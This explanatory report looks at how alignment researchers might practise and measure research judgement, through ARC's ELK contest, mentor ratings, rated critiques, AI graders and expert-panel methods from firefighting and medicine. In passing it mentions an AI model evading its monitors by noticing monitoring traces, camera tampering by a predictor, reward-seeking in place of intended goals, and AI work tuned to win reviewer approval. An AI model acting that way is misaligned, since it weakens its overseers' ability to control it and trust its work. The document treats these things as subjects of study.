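ARC wanted the contest to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. ARC did not report newcomers' results separately, and the winners included established researchers such as Abram Demski, who had published his algorithm for logical uncertainty ten years earlier.

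During the contest, one of ARC's researchers said he would expect a promising newcomer with, say, a degree in mathematics or computer science to produce a decent proposal after about ten hours of reading, ten of clearing up confusions and ten of trying. He expected many existing alignment researchers to need less than an hour once they knew the problem. One experienced researcher reported needing about five hours for the reading and one for the proposal.

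Some newcomers came close to that standard. A manager with some background in machine learning but none in safety research took a week off work to enter. The manager's proposal dealt with ARC's published objections to one class of strategies but failed because of a very similar objection. The manager thought the first three days were worthwhile but was unsure about the last one or two.

Holden Karnofsky is the clearest case of someone improving between attempts. He had almost no formal technical education, though he had often discussed AI safety with Christiano. He spent 10 to 15 hours on the problem, sent the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a batch of rough ideas and got feedback, but did not think he was clearly on track for a prize. After another 10 to 15 hours or so, he had proposals worth $15,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, though he couldn't collect the money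 because he was on ARC's board. By his own account, he still had no solution he was excited about, but he understood the problem well enough to quibble with the details.

There are a few other signs. Before the contest, ARC paid four people for ideas they had already proposed. Two of them, Ramana Kumar, who received $3,000, and John Maxwell, who received $2,000, later won prizes of at least $5,000, Kumar as part of a team of three. In *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, Viteri resubmitted an entry with changes an organiser had asked for, and Viteri won $10,000 in the first round. However, these examples include only people who did well. A commenter on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* described spending a lot of time "fumbling down (what seem to be) blind alleys", and wondered what this implied about their fitness for the field.

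The totals show no improvement. ARC made seven awards for the 30 proposals in the first round, or 23 per cent. Subtracting these from the final figures leaves about 25 prizes for 167 later proposals, or 15 per cent. The lower rate isn't good evidence of decline, because many later entrants were new and their proposals had to survive any counterexamples ARC had added since the first round.

A trainer could measure progress better with ARC's published material, which includes more than twenty strategies and an objection to each. With the objections hidden, trainees could try to break a random half of the strategies before a month of practice and the other half afterwards. If they broke more the second time, that would show that they had become better at finding flaws in ELK proposals. It would take a separate test to show whether they had also become better at alignment research.

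### What the game leaves out

Every entrant accepted ARC's statement of the problem, with its predictor, its reporter and its straightforward questions. The rules even advised them not to worry about predictors that had learned something more complicated than drawing inferences from a model of the world. A counterexample to a strategy can't show that ELK is the wrong problem. One participant later recalled hearing people ask how anyone would safely get such a powerful predictor, and what would remain to be done if ARC succeeded. The participant had learned a lot from the contest but sympathized with the complaint that it had made newcomers think less independently.

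The game can still change how its players see a problem. Christiano and colleagues began by asking how to get honest answers. After four rounds, they had identified a narrower difficulty. The predictor may divide up the world so differently from us that nobody knows which parts of its model correspond to "diamond" or "robber". They came to see the problem this way because the same kind of objection kept defeating different strategies.

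Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, builds an exercise on this. He suggests playing builder/breaker with the whole of alignment as the problem until the player has a vague but plausible plan in ordinary English, then asking which of its words need a better definition before anyone can judge the plan. In his experience, the words that keep coming up include "optimization", "agent" and "values". This practises one part of problem framing, finding where the confusion lies. But the feedback is much weaker than in the contest, because no counterexample shows that a definition of "agent" was the one worth having.

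People also dispute the rule that one possible failure is enough to reject a strategy. Christiano and colleagues defend it by arguing that a method that works for today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another. They also find it quicker to think about simple extreme cases than messy realistic ones. The participant who reviewed the contest would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk.

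A commenter on Demski's post made a stronger objection, that the game drives researchers into "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond. The AI might come to value diamonds, or it might value whatever produces the reward. The breaker raises the second possibility, and researchers drop the simple method for an elaborate scheme. But which one happens depends on how networks learn, and experiments could help settle that. Demski answered that the builder can cite such evidence, especially in a version of the game where the builder claims only that a plan will probably work. He suspected that players who treat every counterexample as decisive are playing the game badly.

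Demski's version is probably better for research, but the strict rule is better for training. Once the builder can reply that a situation is only 2 per cent likely, the two players have to agree on a probability, and they may have no quick way to do so. A trainee could start with the strict rule, provided somebody explains that it is a rule of the exercise and that an idea with a counterexample may still be good in practice.

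In either version, survival does little to show that a proposal is sound. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is sound, and that the breaker finds the flaw in 90 per cent of the rest. Of 1,000 proposals, the 10 sound ones survive, along with 99 of the 990 flawed ones. Only about 9 per cent of the survivors are therefore sound. Survival shows even less when trainees play both sides alone, because whatever made them miss a flaw as builder may make them miss it again as breaker.

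### ELK since the contest

In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not found such a solution. Its next approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay put from predictions that somebody will tamper with the camera. ARC hoped the model would arrive at the two in recognisably different ways. Other groups have also worked on the problem, including EleutherAI, whose *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* studies it in existing models.

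*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a more recent view from a member of staff at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Anomaly detection is mostly "on the back burner" because nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on estimating a neural network's average behaviour by analysing its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, without assuming that untested inputs will resemble tested ones. It conjectures that, for randomly generated networks of any design, such estimates can do at least as well as running the networks on a sample of inputs. ARC already has an algorithm that does better for one simple design.

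This work offers a kind of feedback that ELK did not. Anyone can run a small network many times and measure the error in the estimate numerically. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a second public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on the algorithms in this work. Entrants should get a clearer score than entrants did in 2022, but they work on a question that somebody else has already made precise.

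The same difference determines how much of the breaker's job computers can do. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can verify a proof that a claim has a counterexample, but only if the claim's terms are exact. Christiano and colleagues have only informal criteria for what a model "knows", so their counterexamples are stories that a person has to judge. ARC's newer conjectures about error and running time are much closer to what a checker can handle, though the same staff member concedes that their central word, "mechanistic", has no clear definition.

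Language models don't need exact terms to raise an objection. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) reports that models increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to extend this. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, where he thinks AI output may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. He doesn't say how good models are at finding counterexamples. Even an unreliable model could be useful as a breaker, since one valid objection is enough to refute a strategy and a competent researcher can quickly discard the bad ones. But beginners might abandon a good strategy because of an objection that only sounds right, so they would still need someone to check the model's counterexamples, at least until they could do it themselves.

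## A mentor's ratings of research ideas

A counterexample can refute an answer but can't show whether the question was worth asking, so trainees usually ask someone more experienced about that. A mentor can give an opinion on an idea within minutes, long before anyone could find out whether the idea was good, and the trainee then treats that opinion as the correct answer. Researchers can't directly check how often mentors are right about research ideas, but they can check how often mentors agree with each other.

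### The exercise

The first exercise in *Research Taste Exercises* is to list research ideas and have a mentor you respect rate each one from 1 to 10. You then think about the ratings you disagree with and discuss them with the mentor. Olah treats the mentor's opinion as a quick proxy for the result of a true test, which would take months of work.

Trainees learn more if they predict each rating and the mentor's reasons before hearing them. Suppose a trainee expects an 8 for a new definition of deception and gets a 4. The trainee might have missed a fact, such as that three similar definitions failed on the same case, or a consideration that will matter for other ideas too, such as whether anyone would use the definition even if it worked. Without a written prediction, the trainee can easily feel afterwards that they had expected about a 4. The trainee can also restate the mentor's reasoning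 and ask what the restatement leaves out, which often reveals misunderstandings.

This is a good form of practice because the trainee can repeat it with dozens of ideas and immediately hears the mentor's rating and the reasons for it. Unlike a finished paper, a mentor can also respond sensibly to an idea that nobody has had before.

The accuracy of the ratings is much less certain. Researchers often find out within hours or days whether they designed an experiment well, but it can take months or years to find out whether the project was worth starting. Trainees therefore need a mentor most when they choose projects. But the mentor learned to choose projects from the same slow feedback, and may have seen only a few dozen through to the end.

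Olah also includes dissent from other researchers. Christian Szegedy regrets having listened to his mentors. Sergey Gorbunov advises junior researchers not to listen to advisers at all, because established researchers have their own agendas and graduate school is the only place where people can fail as often as necessary. Gorbunov admits that this warning also applies to his own advice. Olah replies to Szegedy, in part, that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own research agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

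Olah also worries about students who contort their interests into something their adviser will accept, and end up with ideas that are good compromises but poor research. A rating exercise could encourage this, since the easiest way to get high ratings is to propose what the mentor already likes.

### Whether experienced researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, do almost exactly what Olah asks of a mentor. They wanted to build a test for AI models, and to make an answer key they had to find out how much the researchers agreed.

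The ideas came from Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. It was given 93 real proposals from Anthropic's research fellowship and inferred questions that might have prompted them. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own, kept 45, and had the model write three new proposals for each, for a total of 135. One proposal was to test whether an AI system plotting against its monitors would benefit from noticing delays and other traces of the monitoring. The experimenters would compare attacks by models that had seen such traces with attacks by models that hadn't.

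Four researchers scored the proposals in each set of three from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (something a full-time alignment researcher might propose). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for every fifteen proposals. Afterwards they discussed their disagreements in pairs for an hour and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often each researcher's preferences between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

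| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The initial agreement of 53 per cent was barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. After discussion, overall agreement fell slightly. It rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

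Baig and colleagues recommend including a discussion stage, and point out that averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57 per cent. But the rise from 59 to 68 per cent rests on 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, and a difference that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers could also change their stated confidence after talking, so the two figures describe partly different preferences. Discussion may have done more to show people which of their opinions to trust than to improve those opinions. That would still be useful to a trainee, who should ask how confident the mentor is in each rating, both before and after they discuss it.

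For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen answers 77 per cent of the time. That figure ranges from 70 to 82 per cent depending on which pairs the limit removes, and falls to about 70 per cent without the four most frequent proposals. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers, so anyone who practised on this set would mostly be learning those two people's taste.

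In a separate comparison, researchers chose between AI-written proposals and paraphrased human ones, with no discussion and no confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the even split may not mean that the AI's ideas were as good. Baig and colleagues attribute the result mainly to noise and think the reviewers needed more time. A mentor who skims a list of thirty ideas probably gives noisy ratings too.

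### What the noise costs a trainee

We can estimate how often a rater is right from how often two raters agree. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

A = q² + (1 − q)²

which rearranges to (2q − 1)² = 2A − 1. An agreement of 0.53 gives a q of about 0.62, and 0.68 gives 0.80.

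Now suppose a trainee makes the same comparisons and picks the better proposal with probability p. The trainee agrees with the mentor with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals (1 − q) + p(2q − 1). When p rises, agreement rises by only 2q − 1 times as much, so a real gain looks smaller than it is. The number of comparisons needed to detect the gain grows by a factor of roughly 1 ÷ (2q − 1)².

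| Agreement between raters | Chance that a rater is right | How an improvement from 60% to 70% looks | Comparisons needed, relative to a perfect answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.62 | 52% to 55% | 17 times as many |
| 68% | 0.80 | 56% to 62% | 3 times as many |
| 77% | 0.87 | 57% to 65% | twice as many |

With a perfect answer key, a trainee would need about 350 comparisons each before and after training to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent. If the answers were only as reliable as the strongly confident ratings, the trainee would need about 1,000 each time, and with unfiltered ratings about 6,000. The researchers who worked for Baig and colleagues had 90 minutes to make the equivalent of fifteen comparisons. At that pace, a mentor would need 100 hours to make 1,000 comparisons, even if strongly confident about every one. Ratings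 might show that a large group of trainees had improved, but they are close to useless for showing that one person had.

Noise also makes individual ratings hard to learn from. Suppose a trainee picks the better of two ideas 60 per cent of the time and a mentor does so 62 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the mentor is right in only 52 per cent of cases. With a mentor who is right 80 per cent of the time, the figure is 73 per cent. A trainee who hears only the first mentor's scores should therefore hardly change their mind. The discussion in Olah's exercise matters so much because a trainee can judge a reason on its merits even if the score that came with it is unreliable.

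Keeping only the confident ratings also has a drawback. If the other researchers had been right on just 62 per cent of the final 92 pairs, they would have agreed with even an infallible colleague on only 62 per cent. They agreed with the chosen answers on 77 per cent, so these pairs were probably easier for everybody. A trainee who practises on them gets more accurate feedback, but the comparisons may already be too easy. No reliable answers exist for the close calls that would stretch the trainee.

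### What the researchers disagreed about

The calculation assumes that one proposal really is better, which depends on what the researchers disagreed about. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

About a third of the disagreements came from problems that more care or knowledge could fix. In 17 per cent of all disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9 per cent, one didn't know of relevant earlier work, and in 6 per cent both found the text confusing. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. All these disagreements were about questions that have a right answer.

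In a further 21 per cent, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. One researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, leave detectable traces, because it seemed a simple first step worth taking. The researcher's partner found it unoriginal and preferred a proposal that built on evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's views and still disagreed. There may be no right answer in a case like this, and a trainee who learns to predict the mentor's score has learned the mentor's priorities.

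Trainees should therefore find out why a mentor gave an idea a low rating. If it's because a paper already did the work, the trainee should read that paper, but if the mentor simply cares more about novelty, the trainee doesn't have to share that preference.

All 135 proposals were for experiments, and had to suit two fellows with four months and a computing budget. That makes them quite different from conceptual projects, such as working out what it means for a machine to have a goal. It is hard to say whether mentors would agree more or less about conceptual ideas. Some disagreements about how a technique will perform would disappear. But people who disagree about an experimental proposal can settle the matter by running the experiment, and they have no such way to settle whether a definition will be useful.

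### Rating arguments instead of ideas

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, did work with conceptual material. They count a question as conceptual if it has no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by argument. They hypothesize that people who disagree about the answer can often agree on whether a particular argument is good, especially if they know what it responds to. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it runs into trouble if there can be infinite amounts of happiness. This objection is sensible against someone who hasn't considered it, but nearly irrelevant against someone who has defended the theory only for finite cases. We can judge this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

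Their first version contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated some. Each critique gets seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
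| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is as a whole |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives how far the critique refutes the position. If the product is 0.25, someone who had fully accepted the position should become a quarter less confident in it. Suppose a text argues that X and Y are independent and each 50 per cent likely, and that Z follows from either, so Z is 75 per cent likely. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about a third, because without X the probability of Z falls from 75 to 50 per cent.

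One of the texts argues that we can derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers deny. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique finds the "ought" in the second premise, because saying that all her beliefs are true implies that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

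People agreed fairly well about the arguments. Cooper's and Oesterheld's scores differed by about 0.14 on average across 209 critiques they had both rated, measured with a formula that gives the overall score half the weight. Scores from GPT-5, the best AI model at the time, differed from Cooper's by about 0.21.

In a closer test, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed the critiques for seven to eight hours, under instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Their scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. The second range slightly understates the remaining differences, since each person's final scores count towards the average.

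Cooper had also double-checked most of her own scores before the discussion began, which alone reduced their distance from the eventual average from 0.12 to 0.08. She could see AI models' ratings while doing this, but thought rereading had helped much more. Mentors could easily do the same by putting the trainee's list aside after rating it, then rereading it the next day before anyone discusses it.

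Most of the large disagreements were about what a text or critique meant. Differences over the final conclusion mattered much less, and raters sometimes agreed on how strong a critique was while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true. Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters couldn't agree on whether anyone making such a proposal must already have accepted that people would lose this choice.

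The researchers who rated proposals seem to have agreed much less, though the two studies measured agreement differently. There are good reasons to expect more agreement on the critiques. Everything needed to judge a critique is usually on the page, whereas the value of a proposal depends on what happens later. Many of the critiques are also plainly bad, and their average overall score is only a little over 0.3. Most of the critique raters had also built the dataset together, so they shared an understanding of what the scores meant. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

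A trainee could use these ratings as a better answer key than a mentor's single 1 to 10 rating, because separate scores show where a judgement went wrong. Someone who rates the first Aunt Dahlia critique highly will find they were right about its centrality but wrong about its strength. Comparing scores this way is good practice in noticing confusion and checking what follows from a claim. It offers much less practice in judging framings, because nobody rated whether the positions were worth arguing about.

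### AI models as graders

Mentors have little time, so it would help a great deal if AI models could do some of the rating. Whether the models can do this depends on what they are rating.

Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models on their 92 pairs of proposals. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the right proposal 60 per cent of the time, narrowly better than chance. None of the others clearly beat chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48 per cent. One reason was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right 69 per cent of the time when the two proposals answered different questions, but only 31 per cent when they answered the same one. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

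Baig and colleagues also showed the models how particular researchers had scored other proposals. This improved some models' predictions and made others' worse. The models' explanations show that they often used crude rules, such as that a certain researcher "clusters at 3", marks down work based on synthetic data and likes measurements on real software. A trainee who practises predicting one mentor's ratings could easily learn similar rules. The trainee's predictions would improve, and both people might mistake this for better taste. A fairer test would be to predict the ratings of someone the trainee had never practised with.

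Models do much better with arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of how well models reason about conceptual questions. The rated arguments, which now number 1,461, make up 60 per cent of the index. Another 20 per cent is a consistency test, which checks, for example, that a model never assigns "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20 per cent is a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the top score in August 2026, with 73.6 out of 100. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so newer models may well score higher.

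Even a perfect judge would not score 100, because the human ratings are noisy. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible ratings would score about 85 on the arguments and about 91 on the whole index. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the score on the arguments is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts'. If a perfect judge would correlate at 0.85 with the experts, and the experts' errors are independent, then two experts should correlate with each other at about 0.85², or 0.72. The judges of the Chicago students' drawings correlated with each other at only 0.31 on originality. The wide variation in the critiques' quality, which makes them easier to rank, probably explains part of the difference.

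Cooper and colleagues also describe a procedure that would suit training very well. They give a model the scoring rules and several human-rated critiques of a text, then ask it to rate a new critique of the same text. They report that the ratings are fairly accurate. They use this to grade critiques by other models, but a trainee could also write the new critique. The trainee would get detailed feedback on conceptual questions within a minute, as often as they liked. If the feedback is right, this comes closer to what Ericsson described than any other exercise for conceptual work.

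A model's ratings aren't always right. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument an overall score of 0.9 and explained at length why the critique succeeded. A beginner who had written that critique would have come away more confused. Later models make fewer such errors, but beginners are least able to spot the ones that remain. Also, the long critiques that the dataset's creators wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model can do well partly by recognising their style. Trainees who learned from such a model might pick up that style without getting better at critique.

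### When the mentor shares the trainee's mistake

The estimates of how often raters are right assumed that raters make mistakes independently, but people who trained in the same small field probably don't. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes what goes wrong when raters share mistakes. The paper is about AI systems that do alignment research, but much of its argument applies to people.

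They consider tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding which research directions deserve resources, which is what a mentor does when rating ideas. They argue that human approval does not show that work on such tasks is correct. Training a system to win approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Trainees face a much weaker form of the same pressure, because they get a mentor's feedback dozens of times rather than millions and can also think for themselves. If an idea rests on an assumption that the mentor shares, it will get a high rating, and the discussion won't expose the assumption because neither the mentor nor the trainee thinks to question it.

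Shared mistakes also make raters look more reliable than they are. Suppose a mistaken assumption leads every researcher to prefer the worse proposal in 20 per cent of pairs, and that researchers agree on 68 per cent of pairs overall. They always agree on the first 20 per cent, so they must agree on 60 per cent of the rest:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

By the earlier formula, 60 per cent agreement means that each researcher is right about 72 per cent of the time on those remaining pairs. Over all pairs, each is right 0.8 × 0.72, or 58 per cent of the time. Without the shared mistake, the same overall agreement of 68 per cent would have implied that each is right 80 per cent of the time. The formula also has a second solution, in which each is right only 20 per cent of the time. That is far-fetched, but the agreement figures can't exclude it.

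Asking more mentors from the same circle doesn't solve this, because averaging their ratings removes individual errors but leaves the ones they share. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about evidence that an AI system is safe. Ten papers that all rest on one unexamined theory of how AI systems behave are much weaker evidence than ten independent results, even if they look overwhelming.

In another exercise in *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah makes the better suggestion that researchers ask how their own community's taste has been wrong over the last few years, look for a neighbouring school with different taste, and try to state the best version of its view. A trainee could also have someone from that school rate the same list of ideas. Differences between the two sets of ratings would show which ratings depend on assumptions that only one school makes, though not who was right.

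Experimental fields have a stronger check, because somebody eventually runs the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Nearly all of them accepted it without good evidence, and they gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Such correction works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on it in alignment would be dangerous, since people might discover a mistake only after deploying an AI system that causes a catastrophe.

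For experimental proposals, at least, one could compare mentors' ratings with how the projects turned out. Researchers could rate a set of fellowship projects at the start and see after four months which ones had produced anything. Baig and colleagues cite other work that measures research taste by experimental results. Conceptual projects rarely end in a result that settles whether they were worth doing, so a mentor's mistakes about them can go uncorrected for much longer.

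This makes Szegedy and Gorbunov's advice look more reasonable for conceptual work than in general. But most ideas that get a low rating deserve one, and a trainee who never defers will waste years. Trainees can at least keep a list of the low-rated ideas they still believe in, with the mentor's reasons and their own, and return to it when they know more.

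## Scoring trainees against a panel of experts

A single mentor's ratings are noisy, and good mentors have little time. Fire services, armies and medical schools face similar problems when they teach judgement, because the right decision is often uncertain and experts are scarce. One solution is to have several experts work through a case once and record their choices. Any number of trainees can then compare their answers with the experts'.

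### ShadowBox

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised a method of this kind in 2008 to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Gary Klein, the psychologist who wrote with Kahneman about when to trust intuition, later worked with colleagues to adapt it for use without an instructor. They called this version ShadowBox.

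*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes how ShadowBox works. A trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. In one military scenario, Marines have accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children. At each decision point, the trainee ranks a few options and writes down the reasons. The options may be actions to take, goals to put first, cues to watch or information to look for. The trainee then sees how the expert panel ranked the same options, reads a summary of the panel's reasons, and writes down what the experts noticed that they had missed. If the experts disagreed and Hintze could not resolve the disagreement, he added a minority view.

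Trainees are scored on how closely their ranking matches the panel's. Klein and Borders regard the score mainly as a way to keep trainees interested, and expect the learning to come from comparing their reasons with the panel's. The exercise is well designed as practice because the task is clear. The feedback arrives within minutes and shows trainees what to change, though its accuracy depends entirely on the panel.

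Hintze tested the method on 29 newly promoted fire officers, who worked through four scenarios in a day. Fourteen saw the answers of a panel of officers with at least fifteen years' experience, and the other fifteen did not. On the last scenario, the first group averaged 86.9 for matching the panel, and the second group averaged 73.6. Hintze did not adjust for any difference between the groups at the start.

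Klein and Borders tested whether the method would work without discussion. They tried it on handling civilians, a skill the American military needed in Iraq and Afghanistan, where soldiers who were good in combat often antagonised people who might have cooperated. Interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel suggested that those who handled civilians well treated each encounter as a chance to gain trust. The scenarios were meant to teach this outlook.

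| Group | Time spent | Match with panel, first scenario | Match with panel, last scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Marines who saw the panel's answers | 3 hours | 46% | 59% |
| 31 Marines who did not | 3 hours | Not significantly different | 44% |
| 30 Army lieutenants who saw the panel's answers | 47 minutes | 48% | 58% |

Klein and Borders describe the first group's gain as 28 per cent, which is the relative increase from 46 to 59. Each scenario had three or four decision points, so the gain amounts to roughly one extra match in every two scenarios. Repetition without feedback seems to have achieved nothing. The 31 Marines who never saw the panel's answers wrote out their reasons every time, but 14 matched the panel better at the end and 17 matched it worse. Among those who saw the answers, 20 improved and 8 got worse.

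The comparison is flawed because all the Marines who got feedback were at one camp, while about half of those who didn't were at another. However, Klein and Borders found no significant difference between the camps. The lieutenants had no comparison group.

It is also unclear what the trainees learned. Marines tended to assume that an expert would put security first, so the panel's answers confused them. Klein and Borders therefore told them in advance that these experts were skilled at getting civilians to cooperate without angering them. After a slide or two, a Marine could probably have raised his score by choosing the friendliest option. At every decision point, trainees answered what they would do and what they thought the panel would do, and only the first answer counted. That makes pure guessing about the panel less likely, but a trainee who had learned that the panel likes friendliness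 could still score as well as one who had learned to read a tense crowd.

### Partial credit when experts disagree

Medical schools use a panel mainly for testing. In a script concordance test, a doctor or student judges how a new piece of information affects a possible diagnosis or treatment. The "scripts" are the organised knowledge of illnesses that clinicians recall when they meet a patient.

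Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*. A 63-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with weakness on her left side. You are considering a brain abscess, and you learn that she had dental work a month ago. You then choose a number from −2 (an abscess is ruled out or almost ruled out) to +2 (it is certain or almost certain), where 0 means the dental work doesn't change how likely an abscess is.

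Each member of the panel answers the same question alone. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) give the usual scoring rule in *Script Concordance Tests*. The credit for an answer is the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If nine of fifteen panellists chose +1, four chose +2 and two chose 0, an examinee gets full credit for +1, 0.44 (4 ÷ 9) for +2, 0.22 (2 ÷ 9) for 0, and nothing for a negative answer. The final score is the average credit over all the questions, as a percentage.

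Fournier and colleagues keep questions on which the experts disagree, though most examiners would throw them out. They do so because questions with moderate disagreement are better at distinguishing experienced examinees from inexperienced ones, although very wide disagreement is just noise. For important examinations they recommend at least fifteen panellists, and they prefer people with good general experience to narrow specialists.

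Scores rise with experience. *Construct validity of script concordance testing* reports an average of 70.4 for thirteen general practitioners and 64.9 for 105 students. It also reports a larger comparison, in which fourth-year students averaged 68.9 and third-years 64.0. We would expect this pattern if the test measured good judgement, but also if doctors simply came to think more like other doctors, whether or not they were right.

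### Scoring well without knowing any medicine

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, found that because of the test's format and the way examiners select questions, the extreme answers, −2 and +2, earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. They reanalysed the results of one test and found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing an extreme. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have scored higher than most of the people who took the test properly.

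They also objected that the partial credits can be illogical. If seven panellists say a finding makes a diagnosis more likely, seven say less likely and one says it makes no difference, then the two contradictory answers both get full credit and the answer between them gets one-seventh of the credit. Studies of the test's reliability had generally not accounted for the chance that a different panel would have produced a different answer key.

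Lubarsky and colleagues replied that the reanalysed test had only eight experts on its panel. They calculated what someone answering 0 throughout would have scored on three tests with larger panels.

| Test | Panellists | Average examinee | Answering 0 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 42 | 59.3 | 52.2 |
| Neurology | 16 | 67.9 | 53.2 |
| General surgery | 21 | 68.1 | 51.7 |

The trick doesn't beat the average examinee on these tests. But the medical students who took the radiation oncology test averaged 51.6, so a person with no medical knowledge could have matched them by using it. Lubarsky and colleagues accept that this is a serious threat, although they found no sign that real examinees were using the trick. They propose removing most of the questions to which the panel's most common answer is 0, but the test then hardly measures whether a doctor can recognise irrelevant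 information.

Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, doubts that the remedy would last, because students would learn that 0 is rarely the best answer and avoid it. Custers is more troubled by the scoring rule, which treats the majority's opinion as the truth. The panellists also give no reasons, so an examinee who sides with the minority loses credit without finding out why and can learn very little. Custers would not use the test for grading but would allow it in teaching, perhaps as a contest to find the student who thinks most like an experienced clinician.

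Examiners can also ask trainees for their reasons. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 medical students explain each answer in writing and compared the explanations with the panel's. Nearly all the answers that earned credit had reasons that agreed with the panel's, and the reasoning was faulty in nearly all the answers that earned no credit. So students were not getting their marks by luck. But the study also used the panel to judge which reasoning was faulty, so it can't resolve the complaint about majority opinion.

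### Decisions that scientists make

Carl Wieman, a Nobel laureate in physics who now studies teaching, has led work on a case closer to research than diagnosis or crowd control. His group interviewed more than fifty experts in science, engineering and medicine about a real problem each had solved at work. Wieman and Price report in a chapter for the OECD that the interviews yielded a common set of 29 decisions, and that the average expert's account included 85 per cent of them. How the experts made these decisions depended heavily on their field.

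Six of the decisions concern framing the problem. For example, an ecologist curious about changes in animal migration had to decide which environmental factors mattered, whether to look at all migrating animals or only some species, and whether enough published analyses existed to answer the question. Exam writers usually make these decisions for students. Wieman and Price criticise a question from the international PISA tests about when it is dangerous to run in hot weather, because it specifies which variable to study and even how many measurements to take. They would instead ask students which variables could matter and what they need to find out.

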